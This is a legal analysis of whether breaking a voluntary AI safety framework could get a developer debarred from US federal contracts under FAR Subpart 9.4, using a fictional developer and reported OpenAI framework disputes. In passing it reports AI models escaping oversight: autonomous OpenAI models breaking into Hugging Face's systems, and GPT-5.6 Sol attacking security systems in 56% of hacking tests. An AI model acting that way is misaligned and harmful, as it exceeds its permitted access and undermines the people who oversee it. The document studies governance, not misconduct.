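# Whether breaking a voluntary AI safety framework could get a developer debarred from US federal contracts

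## How debarment works and what AI safety frameworks promise

Debarment is a decision by a US government agency to shut a company out of new federal contracts for a set period, usually three years at most. The rules for it are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs how executive agencies buy goods and services. Under the FAR, an agency may debar a company only for a listed cause. Most of these causes are familiar kinds of misconduct by government suppliers, such as fraud, bribery, false statements or a serious failure to perform a contract.

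In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of the companies that build the most capable AI models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four have published a safety framework, a policy on how the developer will test for and guard against severe risks from its most capable models. These frameworks contain promises, such as to run certain tests before releasing a model. Developers began making such promises voluntarily, and no cause for debarment in the FAR mentions them. To debar a developer for failing to do what its own framework says (a framework breach), an agency would have to fit the breach under a cause meant for other conduct, and it is not obvious that any of those causes fits.

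The running example is a fictional developer that sells a federal agency access to its models. In its safety framework, the developer promises that staff will test each new model before release to see whether it could help a person with little training make a biological weapon. The test would take three weeks and a rival is about to launch, so the developer releases its new model without the test. In the initial version of the example, nobody is harmed, no court or regulator has found anything against the company, and its federal contract does not mention the framework.

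### What debarment stops, and for how long

The debarment rules are in *Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Under these rules, a "suspending and debarring official" inside the agency makes the decision, not a court. *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026) lists the Defense Department's debarring officials, who include a deputy general counsel at the Air Force, the senior acquisition executive at the National Security Agency, and the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. When several agencies have an interest in the same company, an interagency committee decides which one leads.

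A debarred company cannot receive new contracts from any executive agency, and agencies may not invite offers from it. The agency records the exclusion in the System for Award Management, a government database that contracting officers must check after receiving offers and again just before awarding a contract. The exclusion also applies to grants, loans and other federal assistance. By default it covers every division of the company, which would matter to a developer like Google, whose AI laboratory is one part of a much larger business. The debarring official can limit it to particular divisions or products, or extend it to affiliates that have had notice and a chance to respond. The government can debar a company that holds no contract if it could reasonably expect the company to bid for one.

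A debarred developer's existing contracts can usually continue unless the agency head decides otherwise. But the agency may not add new work, exercise an option to extend, or order more than the guaranteed minimum unless its head gives compelling reasons in writing. A developer whose government customers renew each year could therefore lose them as each renewal comes up.

An agency head can make an exception to the exclusion for a compelling reason. DoD's examples are that only the excluded company can supply what the agency needs, that the need is urgent, or that national defense requires continued dealings. The maker of one of a handful of leading AI models could readily make such a case. Other contractors also need a compelling reason to give an excluded company a subcontract above $45,000, unless the subcontract is for commercially available off-the-shelf items. An ordinary chatbot subscription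 might be exempt if it counts as such an item.

The Department of Energy's *Part 9*, a revised version of the rules that the department adopted in 2026, explains most clearly how long debarment lasts. The period must match the seriousness of the cause and should generally not exceed three years. The debarring official can extend it, though not solely on the facts that led to the original debarment, and can shorten it for reasons such as new evidence or a change in the company's ownership. A few causes have their own periods, such as up to five years for drug-free workplace violations, but none of these causes relates to AI testing.

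The process starts with a written notice that states the conduct at issue and the cause for debarment the official relies on. The company then has 30 days to respond. If the case does not rest on a conviction or civil judgment and the company raises a genuine dispute about important facts, it may appear with a lawyer, call its own witnesses and confront the agency's. Once debarment is proposed, the company is ineligible for new awards while the official considers the matter.

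Suspension is a temporary exclusion with much the same effects as debarment. An official may impose it during an investigation or legal proceeding if the government needs immediate protection. It requires only "adequate" evidence, a lower standard than the preponderance of the evidence (proof that a fact is more likely true than not) that debarment requires when no court has ruled. An indictment meets the lower standard, and so do official findings by a federal, state or local body. The causes for suspension in the Department of Energy text mostly repeat those for debarment, but they omit the violation of contract terms. To suspend the developer in the running example for breaking a contract term, an official would have to show that the breach also fit another listed cause, or use the catch-all that the suspension rules also contain.

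### Protection and present responsibility

Under FAR 9.402, agencies may debar or suspend a contractor only in the public interest, "for the Government's protection and not for purposes of punishment". They may do so only for the listed causes and by the prescribed procedures, and even then they have discretion not to.

An official may debar a developer that broke a safety promise only if the government needs protection from the company now. The official may not do so simply because skipping a promised test was wrong, or to make other developers take their frameworks more seriously. Suppose the developer has since run the test, found nothing alarming and taken release decisions away from the manager who skipped it. The case for protection is then fairly weak, and remedial steps are among the factors an official weighs. The case is a good deal stronger if the developer hid the omission and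 plans to do the same with its next model.

The official judges what the FAR calls present responsibility, meaning whether the government can trust the company today to deal with it honestly and competently. *Subpart 9.4* uses the term without defining it. The closest thing to a definition is the list of standards that a contracting officer applies to a bidder before each award. In the Department of Energy text, the bidder needs a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics. It also needs adequate organization and controls, including, where appropriate, quality assurance and safety programs for the goods or services it will provide.

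The mention of safety programs may be relevant to a company that sells AI models, but those standards decide whether a bidder gets one particular contract. A company can fall short of them and lose that contract without giving the government a cause to debar it from all others.

### The causes in FAR 9.406-2

*9.406-2 Causes for debarment* (2026) sorts the causes into three paragraphs. They differ mainly in who has to establish the misconduct, and how.

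Paragraph (a) applies to a company that already has a conviction or civil judgment for one of the offenses it lists, and the official relies on that outcome. The definitions of "conviction" and "civil judgment" are broad. A plea of no contest counts as a conviction, and a civil judgment can come from a settlement or stipulation as well as a verdict. The list ends with a catch-all for any other offense that indicates a lack of business integrity or honesty and "seriously and directly" affects present responsibility.

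Paragraph (b) covers only the kinds of conduct it lists, and for most of them the official can find the facts by a preponderance of the evidence, without a court. The first is a violation of a government contract or subcontract "so serious as to justify debarment", such as willful failure to perform or a history of poor performance. For breaches of immigration rules on employment, the Secretary of Homeland Security or the Attorney General makes the finding instead, and the company cannot contest it in the debarment proceeding.

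Paragraph (c) is a one-sentence catch-all that allows debarment for "any other cause of so serious or compelling a nature that it affects" the contractor's present responsibility. It does not mention convictions, contracts or statutes. The official must still prove the underlying facts by a preponderance of the evidence. The text gives no examples of what is serious or compelling enough, so the paragraph's reach depends on how officials and courts have read it.

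The table lists every cause, with what a framework breach would have to involve in order to fit.

| Paragraph | Cause | Could a framework breach fit? |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Conviction or civil judgment for fraud or a crime in seeking, obtaining or performing a public contract | Conceivably, if the developer lied about its testing to win or keep the contract |
| (a)(2) | The same, for antitrust violations in submitting offers | No |
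| (a)(3) | The same, for theft, bribery, falsifying or destroying records, false statements, tax crimes and similar offenses | Conceivably, if the developer faked test records or made false statements |
| (a)(4) | The same, for intentional false "Made in America" labels | No |
| (a)(5) | The same, for any other offense that shows a lack of business integrity or honesty and seriously and directly affects present responsibility | Conceivably, if a court treats the breach as such an offense |
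| (b)(1)(i) | Serious violation of the terms of a government contract or subcontract | Conceivably, if the contract contains the promise |
| (b)(1)(ii) | Drug-free workplace violations | No |
| (b)(1)(iii) | Intentional false "Made in America" labels, without a court ruling | No |
| (b)(1)(iv) | Unfair trade practices, as the FAR defines them | No |
| (b)(1)(v) | Delinquent federal taxes | No |
| (b)(1)(vi) | A principal's knowing failure to disclose evidence of certain federal crimes, False Claims Act violations or significant overpayments tied to a government contract | Conceivably, if the breach led to a false claim for payment and management kept quiet |
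| (b)(1)(vii) | False certification about arms control treaties | No |
| (b)(1)(viii) | Failure to comply with a contract clause on diversity programs (revised text only) | No |
| (b)(2) | Violation of immigration rules on employment | No |
| (c) | Any other cause serious or compelling enough to affect present responsibility | Conceivably, and perhaps without anything more |

The grounds for debarment that concern taxes, drug-free workplaces, immigration, country-of-origin labels, bid rigging, arms control and diversity programs are unrelated to breaking a voluntary AI safety framework.

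"Unfair trade practices" can also be ruled out as a ground for debarment. *Subpart 9.4* defines them as import violations that the International Trade Commission has found, breaches of certain export control agreements, and knowingly false certifications about the foreign content of goods. Despite the name, the definition does not cover violations of the laws against deceiving customers, which a developer might well break by misdescribing its tests.

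Of the six remaining causes, three require a conviction or civil judgment. The contract cause requires the breach of a contract term, and the disclosure cause requires evidence of a specific wrong, such as a violation of the False Claims Act, the law against false demands for government money. The developer in the running example has so far done nothing more than break a public promise about a test, which only the catch-all could conceivably cover.

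### Which version of the rule applies in December 2026

Two versions of the FAR's debarment rules are in use. One is the official text in the Code of Federal Regulations, whose current edition took effect on 13 March 2026. *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (Federal Register, 2025), a rule issued in January 2025, substantially shaped the debarment procedures in that text and brought them closer to the parallel rules for grants and other assistance.

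Most agencies, however, no longer work from the codified text. In 2025, Executive Order 14275 called for reducing the FAR to provisions that are required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. Before formal rulemaking, the FAR Council, which oversees the regulation, posted replacement text for each part of the FAR that agencies could adopt as a "class deviation", a standing departure from the codified rule. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) that virtually all federal agencies have done so. DoD told its contracting officers to use the revised Part 9, which contains the debarment rules, from 17 February 2026. The Department of Transportation (DOT) has had a Part 9 deviation since January.

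Formal rulemaking on Part 9 has begun but is not finished. The first proposed rules, in June 2026, left Part 9 out. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, the FAR Council published a proposal that includes it on 18 September 2026, as FAR Case 2026-011, with comments due by 19 October. The Council gave no date for a final rule. Wiley's running tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), lists only proposed rules so far and notes that they go further than the deviation text in places. The causes for debarment could still change before the overhaul is complete.

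The six causes that might apply to a framework breach have the same wording in both current versions, so it makes no difference which version an official uses. The deviation text raises the threshold for delinquent taxes from $10,000 to $15,000 and drops some worked examples about tax disputes. It also adds one cause, failure to comply with a contract clause titled "Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion).

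That addition has nothing to do with AI, but it shows how a new cause for debarment can be added. The president signed an order on the subject, Executive Order 14398, on 26 March 2026. By 20 April, the FAR Council had posted both a new contract clause and a matching cause for debarment and suspension, according to *FAR Overhaul Updates for Parts 9, 12, 22 and 52* (2026). Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398* reports that contracting officers had to try to add the clause to existing contracts by 24 July, and that a federal lawsuit is challenging the order.

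An ordinary contract violation is grounds for debarment only if it is serious enough to justify debarment. The new cause has no such condition, although the official can still decide not to debar. An administration that wanted to hold AI developers to their safety frameworks could take the same two steps, first adding a contract clause that requires developers to follow their frameworks, then making violation of that clause a cause for debarment. Neither version of the FAR's list currently includes such a cause.

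### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework usually starts with risk thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do to pose a severe danger. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks and for AI that improves itself. A framework then describes how the developer will test whether a model has reached a threshold, and which safeguards it will put in place if so. These might include filters that block dangerous requests, or tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, have a broadly similar structure.

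The frameworks also require someone at the developer to approve a model's release. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and no government official takes part. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, but they still write it themselves.

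The developer can also rewrite its framework. All three companies have revised theirs since first publishing them. OpenAI's 2025 version says that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A party to a contract cannot normally change its own obligations this way. The developer in the running example skipped a biological weapons test that its framework still promised. If it had deleted that promise a week before the release, it would have been hard to say which commitment it broke. The breach is clearer because the promise was still in place, but much depends on how firmly the commitment was worded and what exceptions the framework allowed.

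## What counts as breaching a self-imposed safety framework

Anyone alleging a breach must identify a commitment in the version of the framework in force at the time, then show that it applied to the model in question and that the developer did not keep it. A developer can breach its framework without causing harm or intending to deceive, though harm and intent would matter a good deal to a debarring official.

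On that basis, a developer breaches its framework if it skips a promised test or safeguard, or fails to publish a promised document on time. If the developer and its critics read an ambiguous sentence differently, there is a breach only if the critics' reading is better, which can be hard to settle. A developer that amends its framework just before a release does not break the promise it deleted, though it may break a promise about how it makes amendments. A developer that did everything it promised has not committed a breach, even if its model caused harm.

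### The skipped test

The developer in the running example has revenue of about $2 billion a year and a $60 million contract to give a federal health agency access to its models. The contract runs for one year, and the agency can extend it for up to four more. The developer is also bidding for an Army contract. Neither the existing contract nor the Army's request for offers mentions the safety framework.

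The promise in the framework reads: "Before we release any new model, we will test whether it could help a person with little training make a biological weapon." It has no exception for urgent launches. Nine days before the planned launch, the head of safety testing emailed the chief executive that the test had not started and would take three weeks. The chief executive replied that a rival was about to launch and the test could wait. Nobody told the team that sells to the government. The developer released the model on schedule, with a report on its other tests that did not mention the biological one. The health agency began using the model the following week.

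Releasing the model without the promised test is a very clear breach. Running the test a month later would not undo it, because the developer promised to test before release, but it might help show that the government can trust the developer now. The emails make the breach more serious because they show that the chief executive knew about it. If a software fault had stopped the test halfway and nobody had noticed, the developer would still have broken its promise, but an official would have much less reason to expect another breach.

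### Firm promises and statements of intent

Real frameworks mix firm promises with much looser language. The table sorts some commitments from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) by how firm they are. "High" and "Critical" are the framework's two levels of dangerous capability.

| Commitment | How firm | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Every covered model goes through a set of automated capability tests before deployment | Firm | Releasing a covered model without the tests |
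| Models with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment | Firm, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient | Releasing such a model with no safeguards, or without judging them sufficient |
| OpenAI will publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for major deployments | Firm, though OpenAI may redact or summarize | Publishing nothing |
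| Outside evaluators will test a model if OpenAI thinks the deployment warrants it, "when available and feasible" | Conditional | Very little, since OpenAI decides whether the condition holds |
| The internal safety group may seek independent expert opinions | Not a promise | Nothing |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical capability | Statement of intent | Nothing |

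OpenAI's testing promise is closest to the one in the running example, but it covers only automated tests. OpenAI leaves slower work, such as laboratory studies and testing by human experts, to the discretion of its internal safety group. If the three-week biological test were a laboratory study and the developer had copied OpenAI's wording, skipping it might not have been a breach.

Events in August 2026 cast doubt on the expectation in the last row. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that its upcoming Astra models might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. On 18 August it was still planning the revision. Even if the revision came too late, OpenAI would not have broken a promise, because "we expect" is a forecast.

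*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim in its title that seems largely right about safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the safety group's recommendations, so overruling the group is not in itself a breach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly complains that the standard for safeguards lets a developer call almost any level of protection sufficient. The testing promise is different because an outsider can check whether a test took place without judging whether it was good enough.

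Regulators partly decide how specific these frameworks must be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices California faces as it implements SB 53. The more detail a state requires, the more commitments a framework will contain that a developer can clearly break.

### An ambiguous sentence: GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, described it as the first launch OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, so it chose to apply the associated safeguards as a precaution.

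The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said that one of those safeguards was missing. The framework's entry for High cybersecurity capability lists safeguards that include protections "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These protections are meant to stop a model from deceiving staff or escaping their control while the company uses it widely in-house. The Midas Project read this as a requirement for any model rated High in cybersecurity. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group also alleged a violation of state law.

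OpenAI relied on the neighboring column, where it had described the risk. It had written that a model able to get around its technical controls would be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI read this condition as applying to the safeguards as well. In a note in the system card, it called the existing wording "ambiguous" and said that future versions would make the intended meaning more explicit.

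OpenAI then had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that stand-in tests and the judgment of internal experts supported this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, and it cited the model's results in simulated cyberattacks there as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy".

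The company had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded that this would not be adequate if its framework required a full report on internal safeguards. The allegation therefore depends mostly on what the sentence meant.

The critics have the better reading. The column of safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. A separate entry in the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category, so the cybersecurity entry would add little if it also applied only to autonomous models. In OpenAI's favor, the only misalignment risk described in the cybersecurity entry involves long-range autonomy, so the same limit would be natural for the safeguard.

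The ambiguity was also apparent when the framework came out in April 2025. The LessWrong post said then that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, and called the role of long-range autonomy unclear. That makes it harder to accuse OpenAI of inventing the ambiguity later in bad faith, but it also means the company had ten months to fix the sentence. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and Nolan quoted a post in which Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

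No official finding on the dispute is publicly known. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, returned to the subject in July, after OpenAI models operating on their own broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. He told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, that those models clearly had long-range autonomy. They were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the incident is weak evidence of what that model could do in February.

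The same incident exposed another loosely worded threshold. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can meet the Critical threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had probably met it, but acknowledged to Nolan that the phrase left room for doubt about whether the flaws they used were severe enough.

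A developer could exploit this kind of vagueness by writing unclear promises and later choosing whichever reading suits it. An official who wanted to debar the developer would first have to explain why that reading was wrong, which is much harder than showing that the developer never ran a promised test.

### A missing document: the Astra risk assessments

A document is late only if the developer set a deadline for it. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish its results for major deployments but sets no deadline. OpenAI's announcement of that version, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, promised to publish findings "with each frontier model release". Publishing a month after launch would break the promise in the announcement, but not clearly the one in the framework.

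In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It sets out three tiers of increasing danger for most of these risks. OpenAI also still uses the *Preparedness Framework*.

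In September the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not assigned a risk tier to any major model released since May. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that these models included the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The models' system cards had no sections for the four categories. The Midas Project objected most strongly to the lack of an assessment for loss of control.

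OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. In a statement to *Fortune* quoted by Nolan and Forlini, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity under the *Preparedness Framework*.

The wording of the newer framework supports arguments both for and against finding a breach. OpenAI says it estimates risks using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so it does not promise to assign one every time. It also calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". But it says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches, in the system card or elsewhere.

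For cyberattacks, the missing tier looks like a technicality. The newer framework defines Tier 3 in almost the same words the older one used for Critical, so anyone who knows that Astra is Critical can work out that it is Tier 3. The same is true of biological weapons, where Tier 2 matches High. The complaint about manipulation is weak for a different reason. OpenAI wrote that it was still developing a way to assess that risk and thought monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand.

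The lack of a published loss-of-control assessment is harder to explain away. The older framework has a rating for AI that improves itself, but none for loss of control as a whole. Before the launch, OpenAI did publish some relevant evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). It gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These results are useful evidence about how Astra behaves, but they do not estimate how likely or severe a loss of control would be. Calling the tiers exploratory might excuse OpenAI from using them, but it would not excuse publishing no assessment.

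On the public evidence, the loss-of-control omission looks like a breach, unless OpenAI published an equivalent assessment elsewhere. The breach would be more serious if OpenAI never made the assessment, and so released a very capable model without an analysis it had said it performs, than if it made the assessment but left it out of the system card. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, but a debarring official could ask for the internal report in which, under the framework, OpenAI records its results. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, no penalty or official finding is publicly known.

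### Amending the framework before a release

If the developer in the running example had deleted its testing promise before the launch, it would not have breached its framework, though critics could fairly have said that it dodged its own rule.

OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its framework loosened several commitments. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI had promised in the earlier version that qualified outside parties would audit its evaluations. The new version provides for outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it. According to the post, OpenAI also retreated from a commitment to test versions of its models specially trained for misuse, and did not highlight this change. OpenAI openly removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers, saying other company policies would deal with it. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category with lighter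 commitments.

Deleting a promise does not cure an earlier breach of it. The LessWrong post alleges that OpenAI ignored the audit commitment while it was still in force, which would be a breach.

The note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card is a less obvious example of loosening a framework. OpenAI presented it as a clarification, but it narrowed the set of models that needed misalignment safeguards, and it appeared alongside the model whose compliance was in doubt. On the critics' reading, the note was an amendment that came too late to prevent a breach.

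Revisions can also make a framework stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* while adding monitoring and applying safeguards earlier in development. A rule that treated every amendment as a breach would also discourage stricter revisions.

Some frameworks limit how developers can change them. In its newer framework, OpenAI promises to take material updates to a board committee and to publish the changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Missing that deadline would itself breach the framework. But the rule would let OpenAI amend the framework, release a model the next day and tell the public three weeks later. Customers could rely on the old promise during those weeks, which may matter more under the law on misleading statements than as a breach of the framework.

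A built-in exception can have the same effect as an amendment. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival. A similar clause would not have helped the developer in the running example, because its rival had not yet launched. The clause also covers only safeguards, and the developer skipped a test.

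### Harm without a breach

Developers promise in their frameworks to take certain steps and to reduce certain risks, often only very large ones, so harm from a model is not necessarily a breach. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a criminal used one of its models to rob a bank, that alone would not show that OpenAI had broken any commitment in its framework.

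A developer can release a model with known weaknesses and still keep to its framework. Before the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, outside testers tried to defeat the filter meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. They found six methods that worked on every request in a sample set. OpenAI disclosed this, decided that its other protections were strong enough, and released the model. If someone had later used one of those methods to cause damage, critics could have called the decision reckless, but the framework left it to OpenAI to judge whether its protections were strong enough.

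Harm can still lead to a breach if the developer ignores it. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards when it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, so doing nothing after a serious incident would break that promise. Harm may also prompt an investigation that reveals an older breach. If someone used the model in the running example to work on a biological weapon, the breach would still be the skipped test, but investigators would have a reason to read the chief executive's emails.

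## When the breach violates a government contract

Under the contract cause in the FAR, an official can debar a company for breaking the terms of a federal contract or subcontract, but only if the violation is "so serious as to justify debarment". The FAR gives two examples: a "willful" failure to do what the contract requires, and a "history" of doing it badly or not at all. The official doesn't need a court ruling or proof of dishonesty, which makes this the most straightforward cause to use against a framework breach. But the developer must have broken a contract term, which it hasn't in the initial version of the running example.

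### How a published policy becomes a contract term

An agency that wants a developer's safety framework to bind the developer has to put it in the contract. Posting the framework on a website does not promise a particular agency anything, because the developer did not offer it as part of a sale, the agency did not bargain for it, and the developer can rewrite it at will.

Federal courts are fairly strict about how a contract incorporates an outside document. In *Northrop Grumman Information Technology v. United States* (2008), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears many government contract appeals, required language that clearly identifies the document and leaves no reasonable doubt that the parties meant to include it. In *St. Christopher Associates v. United States* (2008), the same court held that a housing department handbook was not part of the department's agreement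 with an apartment owner, because the agreement had not incorporated it. A contract that merely noted that the developer "maintains a published safety framework" would probably not incorporate the framework, because those words don't oblige anyone to follow it.

The table shows the main ways a testing promise could get into a contract.

| Where the promise appears | Example | Would skipping the test violate the contract? |
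|---|---|---|
| Express clause | "The contractor will test each new model for biological weapons risk before supplying it" | Yes |
| Incorporation by reference | "This contract incorporates version 3 of the contractor's safety framework" | Yes, if the contract covers the new model |
| Proposal | The developer promises the test in its offer, and the award makes the offer part of the contract | Yes |
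| Commercial agreement attached to the order | The developer's standard terms oblige it to follow its framework | Yes, unless another clause overrides those terms |
| Website only | The framework is public and the contract does not mention it | No |

Suppose the developer writes in its offer for the Army contract that it tests every new model for biological weapons risk. If the Army's award incorporates the offer, that promise becomes a contract term. If the Army only uses the offer to score the bidders, skipping a test later does not violate the contract, although the developer may have a different problem if it never meant to keep the promise.

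Commercial agreements offer limited grounds for treating a framework breach as a contract violation. The FAR's standard terms for commercial purchases let a software license become part of the contract, but AI developers' standard terms mostly restrict what customers may do with a model. For example, a usage policy that forbids customers to make weapons does not oblige the developer to test the model.

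The developer's obligations also depend on which version of the framework the contract incorporates. If the contract incorporates the framework "as amended from time to time", the developer can delete the testing promise a week before launch and still comply. If the contract names a dated version, the developer needs the agency's agreement to change its obligations. That protects the agency better, but the version can go out of date, and the developer might still have to run an old test after replacing it with a better one.

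If a contract leaves the framework out altogether, the agency usually can't enforce it through the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing that government contracts carry. Courts use that duty to protect the bargain the parties made, and do not usually add new promises to that bargain.

### Resellers and cloud providers

Some agencies get models under an agreement with the developer itself. In October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, expanded its agreement with Anthropic. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that agencies get 40% off usage-based prices for Claude models, with no minimum purchase. If an agreement like this included a promise to test models, the developer would owe that testing directly to the government.

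Other agencies buy through a reseller or a cloud provider. If a reseller promised the health agency a tested model and the developer skipped the test, the reseller broke its contract. The developer also risks debarment if it made the same promise to the reseller, since the cause for debarment covers subcontracts. But the developer could argue that a general distribution agreement, signed years before the agency bought anything, is not a subcontract under a government contract.

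GSA has changed its approach to this problem several times while writing a standard clause for AI purchases. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have made a contractor responsible for any company that supplied its AI system, whether or not that company was a subcontractor. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to vouch for its AI provider's compliance with every provision, even though its only agreement with that provider was a click-through form it could not negotiate.

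In June GSA instead sorted AI suppliers into four roles, each with its own clause for contractors to pass down, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA then dropped the roles. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final version defines a subcontractor as a supplier that provides goods or services in connection with the contract and handles government data. It requires contractors to pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate a model that processes that data.

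A developer that runs its own model and receives an agency's prompts seems to fit that definition. A developer that licenses its model to a cloud company might not, if the cloud company runs the model on its own servers and the developer never sees the data. Nvidia had lobbied for roughly this result, arguing that obligations should follow the data and not "the model's authorship". That approach is sensible for a clause about protecting data but would work badly for one about safety testing, because the developer is usually the company that promised the test.

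### Voluntary testing agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. If the developer in the running example had signed a similar agreement and then refused to allow the testing, it would have broken a promise to the government itself.

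An unpaid testing agreement is probably not a "Government contract" under the FAR. The FAR defines a contract as a relationship that obliges a seller to provide goods or services and the buyer to pay for them, and a developer that lets federal testers use its model for free isn't selling anything.

The parallel debarment rules for grants and other assistance go further than the FAR. Under 2 CFR 180.800, an agency can debar a company for violating a "public agreement or transaction" if the violation is serious enough to affect the integrity of an agency program. These rules cover some transactions that involve no federal money, and an exclusion under them also blocks new federal contracts. An official might therefore be able to exclude a developer for breaking a testing agreement without using the FAR. The agreement would still have to contain the broken promise, and a developer that agreed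 to give testers access has not necessarily agreed to follow its own framework.

Some paid work raises the same difficulty. The Defense Department announced its 2025 award to OpenAI as an "other transaction" agreement for prototypes, a type of deal that generally falls outside the FAR. Even if that agreement contained a safety promise, OpenAI could argue that breaking the promise did not violate a "Government contract". An official might therefore prefer to rely on the rules for grants and assistance.

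### Willful and serious violations

The FAR does not define "willful", but courts have interpreted the word in other laws. In *McLaughlin v. Richland Shoe Co.* (1988), a case about overtime pay, the Supreme Court held that an employer acts willfully if it knows its conduct is illegal or shows reckless disregard for whether it is, and that carelessness is not enough. In *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr* (2007), a case about credit reports, the Court held that a company does not act recklessly if it follows a mistaken but reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

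The *Safeco* reasoning would help a developer whose framework is ambiguous. Suppose a federal contract had included the sentence about misalignment safeguards whose meaning OpenAI and the Midas Project disputed after the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project's reading is better, but OpenAI's is not absurd, so an official could find that OpenAI violated the contract and still struggle to show that it did so willfully.

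Debarment cases about wages on government projects have taken a similar approach. Until 2023, Labor Department rules allowed debarment for "aggravated or willful" violations of certain overtime requirements. In *Janik Paving & Construction v. Brock* (1987), the Second Circuit upheld the department's power to debar contractors on that basis. The department has since replaced that standard with "disregard of obligations", and its review boards have generally required more than negligence to find it. A typical example of disregard is underpaying workers and falsifying the payroll to hide it. None of these decisions interprets the contract cause in the FAR, so an official could draw on them but would not have to follow them.

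A violation can also be willful without being serious. A contractor that deliberately files a routine report two days late has willfully failed to perform, but debarring it for that would be absurd. The official has to consider what the broken term was for and how much the agency depended on it. The agency's reaction is good evidence of how serious the violation was. If the health agency learned about the skipped test but kept using the model and extended the contract, it would be hard to argue later that the violation was serious.

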